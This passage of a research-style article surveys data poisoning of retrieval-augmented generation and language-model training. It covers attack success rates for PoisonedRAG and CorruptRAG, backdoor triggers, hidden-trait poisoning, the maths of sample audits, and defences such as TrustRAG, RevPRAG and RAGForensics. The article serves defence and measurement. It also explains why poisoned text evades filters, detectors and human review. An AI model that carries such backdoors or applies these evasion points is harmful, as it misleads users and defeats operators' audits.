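In retrieval, adding correct passages that contradict the poison also lowered attack success on two other datasets in the RSB benchmark of Zhang and colleagues. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, PoisonedRAG's success fell from 91% to 21% with the smaller expansion and to 4% with the larger one. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it fell from 65% to 35% and 11%, respectively.

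To contradict a backdoor, documents must show the model behaving normally when the trigger is present. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tested something close to this. Developers sometimes train a model on flawed answers under a prompt that asks for the flaw, hoping the prompt will act as a trigger and the flaw won't appear without it. Replacing 5%, 25% or 50% of those answers with clean ones reduced the flaw under the prompt in every set-up. But this removed flawed answers as well as adding contradictions, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the contradictions. A developer facing a real attacker also wouldn't know which trigger to put in the clean examples.

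Whether clean data contradicts the poison can depend on the poison. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier experiments with hidden traits in which the poisoned data had no trigger. When a quarter of the data came from a model without the trait, the trait barely spread, because the clean and poisoned examples gave conflicting evidence about the same kind of prompt. When the poisoned prompts contained a trigger, similar clean data made the trait stronger. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all their number lists, the rate of German answers fell to zero in all nine settings they tried, including some where it had been above 90%.

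### Does only related data compete with the poison?

A common explanation for both findings is that only clean data about the same input competes with the poison. Most clean passages are unrelated to the target question, and most clean documents don't contain the trigger, so on this account they can't dilute an attack.

The account is nearly right for retrieval if "about the same input" means "scoring above the threshold". Subject matter only roughly predicts score, because gibberish under a real Wikipedia title can outrank a relevant passage, and a well-informed passage on the right subject can score below the threshold.

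The account fails for training in two ways. Data for the same task can make the poison more effective, as the patched digits show. Unrelated data can also keep a model from learning something it otherwise would, as web text did with the invented biographies. Clarke and colleagues cite a study of training on human preferences, in which a backdoor meant to work on any request failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned.

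General damage to a model seems to follow the share too. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models on data with different poisoned shares ε and compared their perplexity on clean text with that of matching clean models. The relative increase roughly followed

Δ ≈ C·εᵃ

They prove that the exponent a would normally be 2 under standard smoothness assumptions. With an exponent of 2, ten times more clean text around the same poison would cut the damage a hundredfold. The exponent in their runs was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time, so the real figure would differ. They also poisoned a larger share of the data than backdoor studies do, and didn't measure backdoors.

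The explanation is therefore a good working rule for retrieval but only a hypothesis for training, where it best fits backdoors with rare triggers.

### What a percentage hides

Measuring poisoned text as a percentage of the corpus makes the same attack look weaker on a larger corpus. It also means that a fixed percentage limit allows more unreviewed text as the corpus grows. Suppose an operator lets unreviewed text make up 0.001% of a corpus. In the Natural Questions corpus, that allows about 27 passages, enough to attack five questions with five passages each. In the full Wikipedia collection, it allows 210 passages, enough for 42 questions. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, it allows 2.6 million tokens, about six times as many as the 250 documents contained.

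A useful report on a retrieval attack gives the number of planted passages per question, the number of questions, k, and the number of clean passages the retriever searched. Readers can't infer that last number from the benchmark's name. Lu and colleagues, for example, indexed only 200 of HotpotQA's 5,233,329 clean passages in their main experiment.

For training, a report should give the length of the poisoned documents as well as their number, since 250 long documents can hold as much poison as 2,500 short ones. It should also give the total amount of training text, because nobody has shown that the number of poisoned documents needed stays flat for every behaviour as that total grows. For the kind of damage Halder and colleagues measured, the poisoned share of the training text is the more natural figure.

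### Auditing a random sample

Suppose an auditor reads a random fraction f of a corpus that contains m poisoned items and recognises each one with probability r. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f·r)ᵐ

| | 5 planted passages | 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% sample, every poisoned item recognised | 4.9% | 92% |
| 1% sample, half recognised | 2.5% | 71% |
| 1% sample, one in ten recognised | 0.5% | 22% |
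| Sample needed for a 95% chance, every item recognised | 45% of the corpus | 1.2% of the corpus |

Random sampling is nearly useless against a single retrieval attack but could work against poisoned training data. However, checking a fixed share of the corpus takes more work as the corpus grows. A 1% sample is about 27,000 passages of Natural Questions, 210,000 passages of the full Wikipedia collection, and 2.6 billion tokens of the largest training set Souly and colleagues used.

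If the auditor spots the trigger in one poisoned document, a text search for it will turn up the others that contain it. Similarly, if a planted passage opens with its target question, the auditor can search for that question to find other passages that contain it.

Recognizing poisoned text is the weaker step. Hundreds of random tokens after a strange phrase are easy to notice, but a note about a software update looks ordinary, and a false claim looks like any other sentence to a reader who doesn't know the answer. Nobody could have identified Clarke and colleagues' poisoned number lists by reading them.

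Testing suspicious data by training on it alone can also fail, because the poisoned lists had no effect until clean lists were added. Ordinary performance tests may also miss a backdoor in the finished model. In Seddik and Seddik's theory, a small poisoned share π changes accuracy on clean inputs only in proportion to π², so a share of one in a thousand has an effect on the order of one in a million.

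### Checking only the retrieved passages

Unlike a model developer, a RAG operator can check only the top-k passages for each question and ignore the rest of the corpus, because no other passages can affect the answer. At k = 5, that means five checks per question whether the corpus holds a hundred thousand passages or a billion. The total still grows with use, and after about 4.2 million questions it would equal the number of checks needed to read the full Wikipedia collection once. But the operator sees each passage alongside the question that retrieved it, which makes a planted passage easier to judge than it would be in a random sample.

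Filters, like majority voting over passages, work within this fixed budget. TrustRAG filters the retrieved passages and then resolves conflicts between them. In the RSB benchmark's tests on Natural Questions, it cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62% to 5% and raised correct answers from 27% to 68%. It also cut the success rate of the second version of CorruptRAG from 88% to 4%. A perplexity filter, which looks for unnatural text, only lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate to 60%, as one would expect when a language model has written the planted passages in fluent prose. Across all their datasets, Zhang and colleagues judged that combined defences like TrustRAG protect only partially.

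A check can work or fail depending on the number of planted passages. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested a detector that looks for suspicious patterns in the retrieval scores. With one planted passage among those retrieved, it stopped 59 of 60 bad answers. With five, it stopped none, probably because all five scores were high and so none stood out the way a single high score does among four ordinary ones.

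Defences can create bad answers as well as prevent them. With one planted passage on HotpotQA, string matching showed that TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 replies and introduced it into 20 others. This exaggerated the harm, since most of those 20 others mentioned the false answer only to question or reject it. When another language model judged which replies endorsed the false answer, TrustRAG lowered the count from 35 to 11 out of 100. Telling the model to be careful with unreliable evidence raised the count from 35 to 61.

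*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) examines the answering model instead of the passages. It records the model's activations, the internal values the model computes while reading the prompt, and trains a small network on them to tell poisoned answers from correct ones. The network caught about 98% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged about 1% of correct ones.

If one answer in a thousand is poisoned, that false-alarm rate produces about ten false alarms for each real detection. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which an operator who rents a model usually doesn't have. Tan and colleagues tested it only on models of up to 13 billion parameters.

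### Tracing a bad answer to its source

The same shortcut works after an attack has succeeded. RAGForensics, the system described in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), starts from a wrong answer that a user has reported. It retrieves the top-k passages for the question again and asks a language model whether each one pushes towards that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. It removes the passages that do, retrieves again, and stops when it has found k harmless ones.

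If the judgements are right, the system examines at most k passages plus the planted ones, regardless of corpus size. That is about ten when k = 5 and the attacker has planted five. On the three usual corpora, RAGForensics classified at least 97.4% of the examined passages correctly and missed at most 3.2% of the planted ones. It kept working when the attacker planted 40 passages per question, and when planted passages contained a sentence claiming to support the correct answer. If the wrong answer persists after the planted passages are removed, the model itself is probably the cause.

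Tracing depends on someone reporting the error, but people often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they may not notice a wrong one. RAGForensics also can't trace attacks meant to produce any wrong answer rather than a particular one. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) also attributes wrong answers to poisoned texts. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) traces an answer from the system's logs to a retrieved passage and then to the characters responsible, so an operator could mask a false sentence and keep the rest of the page.

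A trained model keeps no comparable list of the documents behind an output. Tracing methods for neural networks usually analyse gradients or parameters, so they need access to the model. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) instead relies on the tendency of models to learn poisoned samples more easily than clean ones. It deliberately trains a strongly backdoored model, uses it to find and remove the samples that were easiest to learn, and trains a new model on the rest. Some clean samples are just as easy to learn, so the filter can remove them too. The procedure also takes several rounds of training, which would be very expensive for a large language model. By contrast, a RAG operator who deletes the right passages can correct the answer before the next user asks.
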